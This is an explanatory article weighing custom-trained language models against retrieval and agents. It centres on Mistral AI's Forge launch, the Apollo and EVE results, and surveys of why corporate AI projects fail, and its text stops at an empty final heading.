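# Do companies need their own custom-trained language models?

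## Ways to give a language model a company's knowledge

A custom-trained language model is a general-purpose model that an organisation has given substantial further training on its own documents, code or tasks. The usual alternative is to rent a general-purpose model and give it company information with each question. In March 2026 the French developer Mistral AI launched Forge, a service for building custom-trained models, and a dispute followed over how many companies need them. Much of the dispute depends on where a model's information is stored and how hard that information is to change.

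### How developers train a model, and why it lacks a company's files

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts, grammar and programming languages as by-products of this prediction. The result is called a base model. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that a base model completes text but does not follow instructions.

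Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They often then collect people's rankings of alternative answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can be as simple as whether code passes its tests. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), supervised fine-tuning mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little raw ability. Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that it still changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate layer. New training can therefore damage earlier abilities, which researchers call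 forgetting.

The Allen Institute for AI has published unusually complete figures for training one family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, including roughly nine days of post-training. They estimate that the computing alone cost $2.75 million.

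Ordinary use does not change a model's weights after training ends. A company's expense policy was almost certainly never in the training text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model (one of the most capable general models available at the time), describes training data made up of public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic's web crawler does not open pages behind a password or sign-in, and the model's knowledge stops at June 2026. OpenAI states in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that by default it does not train on what business customers put into its products.

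Lin distinguishes three places where a company can put the missing knowledge: the model's weights, its input (also called the prompt), and stores outside the model, such as databases and document collections. An outside store affects an answer only after software copies a passage from it into the input.

### Methods that change the input

Suppose a company let employees spend up to €500 on travel without approval until last month, when it raised the limit to €800. An employee asks the company's assistant what the limit is.

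The easiest method is to paste the expense policy into the prompt, along with an instruction to answer from it. IBM's *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering* ranks prompting as the option that takes the least time and resources. It needs no training data or machine-learning staff, only someone to write clear instructions and keep the document current. To correct the expense limit, that person pastes in the new version. The method stops working when the documents exceed the amount of input the model accepts, and the company pays for every token of input.

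Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), handles larger collections of documents. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, it searches the index and adds the few best-matching passages to the prompt. The company needs readable documents, engineers to run the search, and rules about who may see what. Once someone replaces the old policy in the index, the next employee who asks gets €800, and the model needs no training. If both versions stay in the index, the search may return the wrong one, but a clerk can find and fix the filing error. Patience (2026), in *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?*, lists other weaknesses, including error rates that level off above zero, slower answers, and upkeep that grows with the collection.

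In an agent, the model can output a request to search, query a database or run code. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes a move from loading all the data beforehand to fetching it "just in time" in this way. For the spending limit, an agent could look up the employee's grade in the staff database and then read the matching figure in the expense system. The finance department would correct that figure in the expense system, as it would have done anyway. Software engineers have to connect the systems, set permissions and test what the agent does with them, and several model calls take longer and cost more than one.

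### Methods that change the weights

Light fine-tuning is brief further training on example questions and answers. Most companies that do it use a technique such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 128,000, under 1% as many. Developers and cloud companies offer light fine-tuning as a service, so a customer needs only a set of good examples and a few people who can judge the results. It works well for tone, layout and narrow tasks such as sorting complaints. If some of the examples mention a figure such as €500 and that figure changes, someone has to rewrite them and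 run the training again.

Continued pre-training resumes the first stage of training on raw company text, such as manuals, contracts, reports and code. It requires either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train, or a developer willing to give access to its own. It also requires a great deal of text and specialised staff. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the information company Thomson Reuters used a mixture of 200 billion tokens and a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers. Companies usually mix in general text to limit forgetting. Continued pre-training handles the spending limit poorly, because years of policies, forms and emails in the training text may contain the old figure, while only one month of documents contains the new one.

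Reinforcement learning on company tasks needs fewer documents but more preparation. The company builds a practice environment with tools like its own, writes tasks, and defines a score for good work, which takes both machine-learning engineers and experienced employees. The model then makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. A sensible scorer would reward opening the current policy before answering, so the model doesn't have to store the limit in its weights. If the scorer still counted the old €500 limit as correct, the model would learn that mistake, and the company would have to fix the scorer and train again.

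Training from scratch starts with random weights and repeats every stage of training, including pre-training. The company chooses all of the data but must also supply the general text that teaches a model ordinary language. The work takes many people. *Olmo 3*, which describes a model that is modest by frontier standards, lists more than sixty authors. Like any other model, the finished model won't include later changes to the company's information, so the company must train it further or put the new information in the prompt.

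### Why a trained model may repeat the old limit

Training raises the probability of the new answer. It does not delete the old one, and two experiments from 2026 measured the consequences.

In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues used LoRA to replace facts in a small open-weight model, Qwen-3-4B. When a question was worded as it had been in training, the model gave the new answer 97 or 98% of the time. When the question was reworded, it gave the new answer only 25 to 69% of the time, depending on the set of facts, and the old answer 4 to 10% of the time. The second test is closer to how employees would use the model, since they don't all phrase a question the same way. The researchers then trained a different batch of facts into the same added weights, and in 17% of cases an old answer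 came back. Their improved training method cut that to 8%, so part of the problem comes from the training method and may shrink further.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained twenty invented facts into a model of similar size, one after another, to see what happened to the earlier ones. Before this training, the model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading when the relevant fact was in its prompt. After the last update, it had to answer from its weights and was graded more strictly. Its accuracy on the first nineteen facts was then 1% if the training had only repeated each fact, and 46% if it had used 24 varied examples per fact. When the model failed on a fact entirely, its wrong answers mostly contained material from a later fact. A company that trained in a correction to its travel limit could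 therefore cause the model to get the hotel limit wrong.

O'Neill and colleagues tested small models on facts that mostly contradict common knowledge, which may be harder to store than a routine company figure. Their exact percentages probably do not apply to a large model trained by a professional team, but the difference in procedure does. With retrieval, somebody updates a figure by replacing a document, while training requires a team to prepare examples, run the update, and test the new figure and much else. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that information in weights is hard to inspect and delete, and gives this as a reason why most agents in use keep information in external stores.

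A company that trains its own model can still use retrieval, and for figures like the spending limit it probably should.

### Three kinds of institutional knowledge

Mistral AI's launch post, *Mistral Forge*, names engineering standards, compliance policies, code, operating processes and years of past decisions as the internal knowledge companies rely on. This knowledge falls into three kinds that may need different methods, though people often call all of it institutional knowledge.

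Some of a company's knowledge is facts that a person could look up, such as the spending limit, the terms of a customer's contract, or who approves an invoice. These facts change often and somebody has usually written them down, so retrieval or an agent is the natural way to give them to a model.

Private languages and formats are harder. A model can write an in-house programming language or a firm's own notation badly even with a full manual in its prompt, because it has learned from thousands of examples of Python and none of the private language. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* gives two examples from Mistral's customers, an internal language at the telecoms company Ericsson and the trading languages of hedge funds. A coding test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. They changed how certain programming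 functions work and asked their small model to write programs using the changed versions. On the first attempt, 15% of programs passed when the prompt described the change, compared with 18% after LoRA training and 20% with their own method. Training did only slightly better than the description, but it was light training.

A company's knowledge also includes ways of working, such as which source a lawyer checks first, when an engineer should escalate a fault, or what counts as a finished review. Often nobody has written these down, so retrieval cannot find them. A company can try to put them into instructions, train the model on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning in a copy of the real working environment. Lorica found that companies with their own models often use reinforcement learning in this way, to teach the model how work gets done as well as what to know.

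### The two positions

Mistral argues that models trained mainly on public data lack the knowledge companies rely on, and that training on internal data teaches a model the organisation's vocabulary, constraints and habits. Agents built on such a model should then pick the right tools and follow procedures more reliably. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that standard fine-tuning services are enough for a proof of concept but not for the performance customers want.

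Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues that most companies need a model that is accurate enough and has reliable access to their own context. General models with good prompts or light fine-tuning can handle common uses such as customer service. Full custom training makes sense for a small group of companies, such as those in semiconductor design or pharmaceutical research.

Light fine-tuning therefore counts as using a general model. A firm that rents a model and adjusts its tone with a few examples has not taken Mistral's advice. The disagreement is about deeper training, so "custom-trained model" here means one that an organisation trained from scratch, or one that has had continued pre-training or extensive post-training on an organisation's data. The product page for Mistral AI's *Forge* also lists LoRA, so a Forge customer may end up with a lightly tuned general model.

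## Mistral's argument for Forge and the first replies

According to Mistral's company history, it launched Forge on 17 March 2026, during the chipmaker Nvidia's conference in San Jose. Mistral argued for Forge in a launch post and in an interview that Salamanca, its head of product, gave to VentureBeat. Journalists covering the launch added their own claims, some of which are now attributed to Mistral.

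### The steps of the argument

In its launch post, Mistral AI argues that public training data lacks a company's internal knowledge, and that training is the way to close this gap and make agents more reliable. Salamanca justifies going deeper than light fine-tuning by claiming that fine-tuning services stop at a proof of concept. Salamanca also told VentureBeat that every competitor can rent the same general models, so a company that wants to get ahead has to use its private information and create its own model.

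Hardly anyone disputes the claims about public data and internal knowledge. They show that a general model lacks something, but either custom training or retrieval could supply it. Mistral expects agents to keep retrieving company documents, and to do so faster and more accurately if the underlying model knows the company's terms. Mistral does not argue in the launch post that retrieval fails. The summary of Forge's thesis as "RAG is a workaround, not a solution" comes from Patience, the Futurum analyst.

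Salamanca came closer to that view when VentureBeat brought up agents. Many companies connect a frontier model to their systems through MCP servers, which are programs that give a model access to tools and data in a standard way. Salamanca replied that some customers had problems "no MCP server would ever solve", and that even a company relying entirely on agents needs reinforcement learning to get the right level of performance. The interview contains no test results to support these claims.

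Private information can set a company apart through retrieval as well as training, because competitors can't search its private files or train on them. The claim about competitive advantage therefore supports training over retrieval only where training gets more out of the same information.

Experiments could settle Salamanca's claim about fine-tuning. Mistral had sold a fine-tuning service, and Salamanca described its method as the standard of "a couple of months ago". She also granted that existing models "can get you very far". VentureBeat's reporter viewed fine-tuning more favorably than Salamanca did, adding that light fine-tuning works well for many products already in use.

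The best-known line about the launch comes from *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap*, a report on the Techstrong news site. It opens with a "graveyard" of failed company AI projects and blames the failures on models that do not understand the business. TechCrunch framed the launch similarly. Mistral's own post gives no failure rate and does not discuss why projects fail.

### What a Forge customer buys

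Forge packages the training methods that Mistral uses for its own models. A customer can train a model on internal documents, code and records, followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For preference training, Forge offers direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In the online version, the model writes new answers during training and a judge ranks them. Customers can also use reinforcement learning with their own tasks and scores. During training, Forge tracks results on the tests a customer cares about, to catch forgetting early. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, can launch training runs and look for good settings.

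Mistral also helps customers collect and clean data and generate synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes. Companies often have plenty of documents but few examples of questions with good answers, and a model can write those examples from the documents.

Customers can train models on Mistral's computers or in their own data centre. If they use their own, Salamanca told VentureBeat, Mistral never sees the data and doesn't charge for computing. The customer pays a licence fee for Forge, plus optional fees for data services and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. Neither the launch post nor the interview gives a price, so outsiders can't work out whether a gain in accuracy is worth the money. Patience listed pricing among the things to watch, and asked whether Mistral would charge by use or negotiate less transparent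 contracts.

*Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap* quotes Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, on another reason to buy Forge. He argued that a small model cannot be as good as a large one at everything, but a customer can choose which abilities to strengthen and which to give up. This argument is as much about running costs as about private knowledge, because a company with no secrets might still want a small, cheap model that does one job well.

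### Why "trained from scratch" is misleading

The Techstrong report describes Forge as a way to build models "trained from scratch" on a company's own data. A few paragraphs later it says Forge draws on Mistral's open-weight models, including Mistral Small 4, but a model built on Mistral Small 4 isn't trained from scratch. VentureBeat's reporter also used the phrase "trained from scratch", although Salamanca confirmed in the interview that Forge worked with Mistral's own models and would later support other open ones.

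The confusion probably comes from the word "pre-training". Mistral uses it in the launch post for learning from large internal datasets, and in most cases this must mean continued pre-training of an existing model, because few companies have enough text to train one from scratch. The European Space Agency (ESA), one of Forge's launch partners, took part in a project that gathered 5.3 billion tokens of text about Earth observation and Earth science. In *EVE*, Atrio, Lopez and colleagues (2026) judged this too little even for continued pre-training alone, so they combined continued pre-training with other kinds of training. The developers of Olmo 3 used up to about a thousand times as many tokens.

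Mistral trains its own models from scratch. Its Large 4 model has a trillion weights and took roughly two months to train on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). On a page about its custom training services, Mistral offers customers everything "from fine tuning to full pre-training". The most likely example of training from scratch on that page is Phoenix, a series of models for HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Home Team. Mistral says Phoenix was pre-trained on material relevant to the agency and on ten languages spoken in Singapore, but does not say whether training began with random weights.

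### The ancient manuscripts

Salamanca told VentureBeat about a public institution whose ancient manuscripts had damaged sections. Available models could not fill in the missing text, she said, because "they've never seen the data", so Mistral built one that could. She did not name the institution, but her description closely fits Apollo, a language model for Ancient Greek that the Austrian Academy of Sciences (2026) announced two days after the Forge launch. The academy worked with Mistral and a company in the Reply group, which is also on Forge's launch list.

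Apollo's developers, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, published detailed results in *Apollo Restore* (2026). They started from a Mistral Small base model with 24 billion weights and trained it on about 600 million words of Greek written between antiquity and 1900, together with transcribed papyri and inscriptions. They hid stretches of up to 25 characters and trained the model to fill each gap using the text on either side. Scholars often cannot tell how much text a torn papyrus has lost, so the developers gave the model the correct length for some gaps, and a range, a wrong length or no length for others.

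The team then compared Apollo with frontier models on 200 artificial gaps in everyday documents such as letters and receipts, weighting each gap length from 1 to 20 characters equally. When the team gave the models the length of the gap, Apollo's first suggestion was right 44.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8's 15.1% and GPT-5.1's 10.3%. Without the length, Apollo scored 36.6% and neither frontier model did better than about 10%. Stronger general models have come out since, so the lead may have narrowed, but a threefold difference is large. None of the frontier models in the main results could search a database of Greek texts.

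Lighter training had already achieved part of this. Cullhed (2024), in *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights without first training it on a large body of Greek text. McGovern and colleagues compared Cullhed's model with their own, Apollo. On real gaps in everyday papyri, where an editor had already proposed a reading, Apollo's first suggestion matched the editor's 63.0% of the time and Cullhed's 55.5%. Editors mostly restore gaps of one to three characters. On artificial gaps, where long gaps counted as much as short ones, Apollo led by 43.2% to 15.5%. The extra training seems to have helped most on the hardest gaps, although some of Apollo's lead may come from its size, which is three times that of Cullhed's model.

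Twenty specialists judged restorations without knowing where they came from. On everyday papyri, they preferred Apollo's reading in 59% of cases and that of Cullhed's model in 14%. Apollo did less well against human editors. Where its first suggestion differed from the published reading, the specialists preferred the editor's 55% of the time and Apollo's 16%. McGovern and colleagues stress that Apollo's reading was at least as good as the editor's in 77% of cases, but this total includes the many gaps where the two agreed.

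Mistral (2026) promises "Hours, not years" for deciphering and restoring inscriptions on a customer page. *Apollo Restore* reports a much smaller saving in a timed experiment. Specialists working on short excerpts took a median of three minutes without Apollo. With Apollo, the average time fell by 1.3 minutes per text, and the work went faster on 11 of 20 texts. The specialists valued its help with difficult gaps more than its speed, and complained that it handled stock phrases inconsistently. The team plans to add retrieval to deal with this.

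Apollo shows that custom training can beat general models by a wide margin on an unusual task. It gives weaker support to Mistral's argument about private knowledge, because most of the Greek text is in the public domain or openly licensed, and the team intends to release the model's weights. General models probably did worse more because they lacked concentrated training in this kind of restoration than because they lacked access to private documents.

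### The hedge fund

Salamanca's other main example, the private trading languages of hedge funds, does concern secrets. Mistral helped one fund design tests for its language, then used reinforcement learning to train a model that did better on them. According to Salamanca, the result gave the fund "the competitive edge that was needed".

The example is plausible, but Salamanca named neither the fund nor a score, and did not tell VentureBeat which other models had taken the tests. It is also unclear whether the fund kept some tasks out of training. A model trained on the test tasks can score well on them and still write poor code for a new strategy. Hedge funds have good reasons for secrecy, but as a result the only account comes from the seller. Salamanca did name the customer in her third example, which involves Ericsson's internal programming language.

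### Objections from Futurum and Gartner

Patience replied on 25 March that full custom training suits only a small group of companies. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* similarly predicted that many would prefer "faster, simpler options", but Patience also explained why the group might stay small.

One reason is the state of company data. In a Futurum survey from the first half of 2026, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data instead of using it. To address this, Mistral sells help with the data and lends out its scientists. Patience accepts that this makes a project easier to start but does not think it solves governance, which includes deciding which version of a document is in force and who may see it. Poor data also harms retrieval, though a company can correct a search index more easily than a model's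 weights.

Patience also asked whether the underlying model matters less once companies use agents. If an agent finds documents, runs tools and can call any frontier model, its owner can switch to a better model whenever one appears, whereas the owner of a custom model has to maintain it. Mistral's reply is Salamanca's point that agents themselves need training in how a company works. Patience regards Forge's reinforcement learning as a direct but early attempt at an answer. *Own Your Intelligence*, a newsletter essay, argues the opposite, that more companies will need custom training if agents take on more work that depends on specialised knowledge. That would follow only if general models' ability to pick up this knowledge from documents and instructions does not improve at the same pace.

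The research firm Gartner focused on the work after the first training run. The public summary of its *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) advises companies to weigh customisation and ownership against the extra burden of maintaining the model, governing it and finding skilled staff. Mistral says it designed Forge for repeated retraining, with tests before each new version goes into use. Its scientists can also fill gaps in a customer's team, so the work becomes easier, though the customer still pays for it.

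Apollo illustrates the upkeep a custom model needs. Its base model dates from March 2025. Mistral released Mistral Small 4 a year later, in the same week as Forge, and McGovern and colleagues published their results on the older base that September. To benefit from a newer base model, they would have to repeat the training and the tests. A company that rents a frontier model gets improvements without training anything, but it still has some maintenance to do. Salamanca described customers whose products broke when a new version of a rented model gave longer answers than the old one.

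### Results since the launch

Patience wanted Mistral to publish, within two quarters, comparisons between models trained with Forge and retrieval systems built on models from OpenAI and Google. *Apollo Restore* includes frontier models but no such retrieval system in its main results. *EVE*, which Atrio and colleagues published in April with two co-authors from Mistral and one from ESA, comes closer to what Patience wanted on retrieval, but its main comparison is with other open-weight models.

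The EVE team started from Mistral Small 3.2, also a 24-billion-weight model. They used models to rewrite the scientific text as study material and question-answer pairs, then trained on about 33 billion tokens. More than half of this was general material, included to prevent forgetting. They also tried LoRA, but found that their own method better balanced new knowledge with old abilities. Finally, they averaged the weights from ten training runs and applied preference training.

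Atrio and colleagues tested the result with questions about Earth observation and Earth science. A panel of language models marked the answers to the open questions, some of which came with source documents, as they would in a retrieval system. The scores below are out of 100. The last two columns use different questions, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| Model | Multiple choice, one correct answer | Open questions, no documents | Open questions, documents supplied |
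|---|---|---|---|
| EVE-Instruct (custom-trained) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (its starting point) | 83.5 | 91.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 81.8 |

Custom training raised the Mistral model's score by about six points even when the model was given the relevant documents. This supports Mistral's claim that training can improve on retrieval alone. But Qwen3, an open model of similar size without this training, scored even higher with the same documents. In paired comparisons, the judges preferred EVE's answers to Qwen3's 52% of the time, so the two were roughly level. Someone who only needed answers from supplied documents could have done about as well by choosing a different free model.

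The training did not damage general abilities. The score on Mistral's internal tool-calling tests rose from 87.9 to 90.9, which modestly supports Mistral's claims about agents, though the tests were not run inside a customer's own systems. The finished EVE service also retrieves information from about 365,000 documents, and it served 350 people in a six-month pilot.

EVE and Apollo both began before Forge went on sale. EVE's pilot started in September 2025, and the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Decoding Antiquity* dates the start of Apollo, the Greek project, to that October. The two projects therefore provide more evidence about Mistral's training methods, which Forge packages, than about what an ordinary customer can achieve with the product. EVE was also trained mostly on scientific publications, so it provides little evidence about training on a company's internal files.

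For its other customers, Mistral has mostly published aims rather than results. On its services page, Mistral writes that its work with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, "aims to generate clear benefits" for ASML's customers, but gives no measurements. ASML is also an investor in Mistral and led its funding round in September 2025. In its entry for HTX, Mistral predicts more accurate answers for officers, again without figures. Mistral claims to have over 100 custom models in production, but that count may include models that were only lightly fine-tuned.

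Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, still offered Forge in October 2026 and displayed the logos of ASML, Ericsson and ESA. In September, Mistral announced a partnership with the data company Cloudera to train models on customers' private records. Cloudera's Abhas Ricky called general-purpose models "the starting point, not the finish line", and gave loan decisions and production runs as examples of records worth training on. The announcement contains no results from a model trained on either kind of record.

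## Why company AI projects fail: the MIT study and other surveys

Researchers who have looked into failed company AI projects mostly give reasons other than the one in Techstrong's report on the Forge launch, which blamed models that do not understand the business. If that were the main cause, custom training should rescue many of these projects. Some of the complaints the researchers recorded do fit Mistral's argument.

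### Where the 95% figure comes from

The most widely quoted failure rate, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. They produced the report with NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Shares in many technology companies fell sharply when the figure became news in August 2025, according to Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

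Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% figure covers only "task-specific" tools, meaning software that a company buys or builds for a particular job, such as checking contracts. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. By comparison, 50% had piloted a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 40% had put one into use.

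Most of the 95% therefore never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours calculates that about a quarter of the organisations that did run one succeeded. The success rate per pilot may be different, because the researchers counted organisations and one organisation may run several pilots. The numbers are also small. Wiblin infers that the 5% represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed, which would mean that only about ten had run a pilot.

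The researchers define success in more than one way. For the chart behind the 95%, a project succeeded only if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. The researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot, which they accept may be too soon for complex systems. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, criticised them for not explaining how they calculated the 95%, and for counting pilots with some benefit but no lasting profit as failures.

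The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that about 95% of difficult corporate IT projects fail anyway, so the same failure rate for AI projects would not be unusual.

### The "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues also asked executives and users how often they met various obstacles. The most commonly reported was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output, poor user experience, lack of support from executives, and difficulty managing change. The scores measure how often people reported each obstacle, not how many projects it stopped.

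The complaints about quality give Mistral's argument some support, since a model that lacks context gives worse answers, as Challapally and colleagues also note. But in one of their examples, a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool found it rigid and still preferred ChatGPT for drafting. The vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. If that is true, the tool's weakness was in the software around the model, and a better-informed model would not have fixed it.

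The researchers mainly attribute the failures to a "learning gap", meaning that most of the tools did not remember feedback or adapt to how people worked. Users complained that they had to explain the same background every time, they could not fit the tool to their own procedures, and it broke down in unusual cases. One lawyer said that ChatGPT did not remember her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

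Custom training would close only part of this gap. Suppose the lawyer corrects a clause on Monday because a client always insists on a certain wording. Her correction does not change the model's weights, even if her firm trained the model on every contract it ever signed, so the model can make the same mistake on Tuesday. To prevent this through training, the firm would have to turn her corrections into examples and train the model again. Software can prevent it at once by saving the correction as a note and adding the note to the prompt when she next works for that client.

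Training would help more with the complaint about repeated explanations, because a model that had learned the firm's standard clauses and vocabulary would need less background in each prompt. The firm could also save the lawyers' corrections for occasional reinforcement learning, so that the model eventually stops making the mistakes they correct repeatedly.

Challapally and colleagues recommend agents with lasting memory and name NANDA among the technologies that could support such agents. Wiblin points out that all four people named on the report work on AI agents. Their diagnosis may still be right, but like Mistral, they have a stake in it because they attribute the failures to the lack of something they are developing.

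The MIT study's best evidence for Mistral's view is that the tools that struggled often involved complicated internal logic or a company's own rules of thumb. A general model would be most likely to lack institutional knowledge in these cases. However, the study also found that tools needing extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage, and custom training is a demanding form of customisation. The study gives no figures for either pattern.

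### Bought and built tools

Challapally and colleagues report that tools companies obtained through outside partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools they built themselves. They warn that companies that buy may differ from companies that build, for example in technical skill or appetite for risk, so the choice to buy or build may not explain the difference.

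The figures are also inconsistent. If outside tools succeeded two-thirds of the time and internal ones a third of the time, the overall success rate must be between one-third and two-thirds. The 95% chart implies a rate of a quarter, so the two results must rest on different definitions or samples. In one table, the researchers label the 66% and 33% as percentages "of deployments", so these figures may be shares of all the tools that reached deployment rather than success rates.

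We can learn little about custom training from either reading. A company can buy a tool with a custom-trained model or build its own tool around a rented model, and the report does not separate these cases. A Forge customer would probably fall into a third group, where an internal team and a vendor develop a tool together. The researchers had too little data to give a figure for that group.

### Studies of what went wrong

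For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers gathered longer accounts by interviewing data scientists and engineers who had built machine-learning models. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* reports that there were 65 interviews and that RAND cited estimates that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. That contradicts Goedecke's claim that AI projects are nothing special, but the 80% figure comes from earlier estimates, not from RAND's interviews.

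The interviewees described five kinds of failure. Leaders chose the wrong problem or expected results too soon. Engineers pursued interesting technology for its own sake. Companies lacked suitable data, or did not invest in the systems needed to put a model into use. Some tasks were beyond what AI could do at the time. This last problem has changed the most since 2024, because models can now handle many tasks they could not then.

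Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a study in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed in-house AI projects at a multinational fashion company as they happened, so it did not depend on people's memories. They spent October 2019 to December 2023 alongside the company's software developers. Karunakaran traces the projects' shortcomings to early dealings between developers and other employees. The University of Queensland's *Question the hype* reports a similar conclusion from a review of published failures. Usually the project did not serve the company's strategy, the data sat in the wrong places, or managers underestimated the work of turning a model into a working system. Most of the failures had little to do with how well the data science worked.

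These older studies weaken the claim that training on company data prevents failure, because many of the projects they cover involved training a model for the organisation and still failed. Most of those models made predictions from data, such as forecasts, so the comparison with language models is loose. But a custom-trained language model can also fail because nobody needed the answers it gives.

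The most detailed recent study, *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), examined 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations. All were in regular use and producing measurable value. Asked what was hardest to fix, 77% of respondents named change management, data quality or process redesign. In 61% of cases, an earlier AI project at the company had failed.

Those earlier failures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. A translation company, for instance, first failed at using AI for recruiting because it had not accounted for bias in the screening and had expected AI to fix a broken process. On the second attempt, the chief executive took charge and the team reorganised the recruiting process before automating it. They built the new system in about a month, and it cut the time spent on each role from three hours to three minutes. Pereira and colleagues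 say the technology did not make the difference, but it had also changed, since the new system used hiring results to improve its screening.

The choice of model was critical in 19% of their cases, although they write in the foreword that the difference between good and bad outcomes "was never the AI model". In another 42%, companies could have swapped one model for another freely. The choice was never critical for routine work such as sorting support requests, but it was critical in 35% of cases involving advanced work such as complex coding or compliance analysis. Mistral would expect its customers to be in the second category. These figures are about which model a company chose, however, and few of the cases involved training one. In one that did, a cybersecurity vendor built its product by extensively fine-tuning Llama, an open-weight model. A retailer, by contrast, cancelled its contract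 with a specialised vendor and rebuilt the product with Claude.

In 75% of the successful cases, respondents called their company's own data a key part of their AI strategy, although only 6% of projects began with data that was fully ready. Most organisations kept their data in scattered systems, and those that connected the systems through retrieval or agents did as well as those with everything in one place. This supports Mistral's claim that internal knowledge is valuable, but it also shows that companies can often use that knowledge without training a model on it.

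### Surveys of use, returns and obstacles

Larger surveys give a better idea of whether companies are giving up on AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis analyzed the same survey and found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

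These figures do not suggest mass abandonment, but they cannot rule out a good deal of it. The survey counts firms that use AI, so a firm can cancel several projects and still count as a user, and new users can replace those that stop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used answers from about 117,000 businesses and found that 57% of AI users applied it in only three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. It also found that firms with broader use performed better commercially, though this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

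Returns from AI are still small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. This result is not directly comparable to the 95% figure because it covers whole firms, including those that barely use AI, and a successful project in one department might not show up.

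Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 finance executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They estimate that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% that year. The executives perceived larger gains, perhaps because improvements take time to show up in revenue. If so, many projects that look like failures after six months need more time to show results.

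The surveys cover why firms and workers avoid AI more than why projects fail. Among firms that had not invested in AI, Baslandze and colleagues found that the main reasons were immature technology, untrained staff, privacy and uncertainty about what AI can do. An executive who calls the technology immature might mean that models lack company knowledge, but might equally mean that they make mistakes or cost too much to supervise. In North Carolina, about 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their work, the Independent Tribune reports. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly half of workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security.

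### Which causes training could fix

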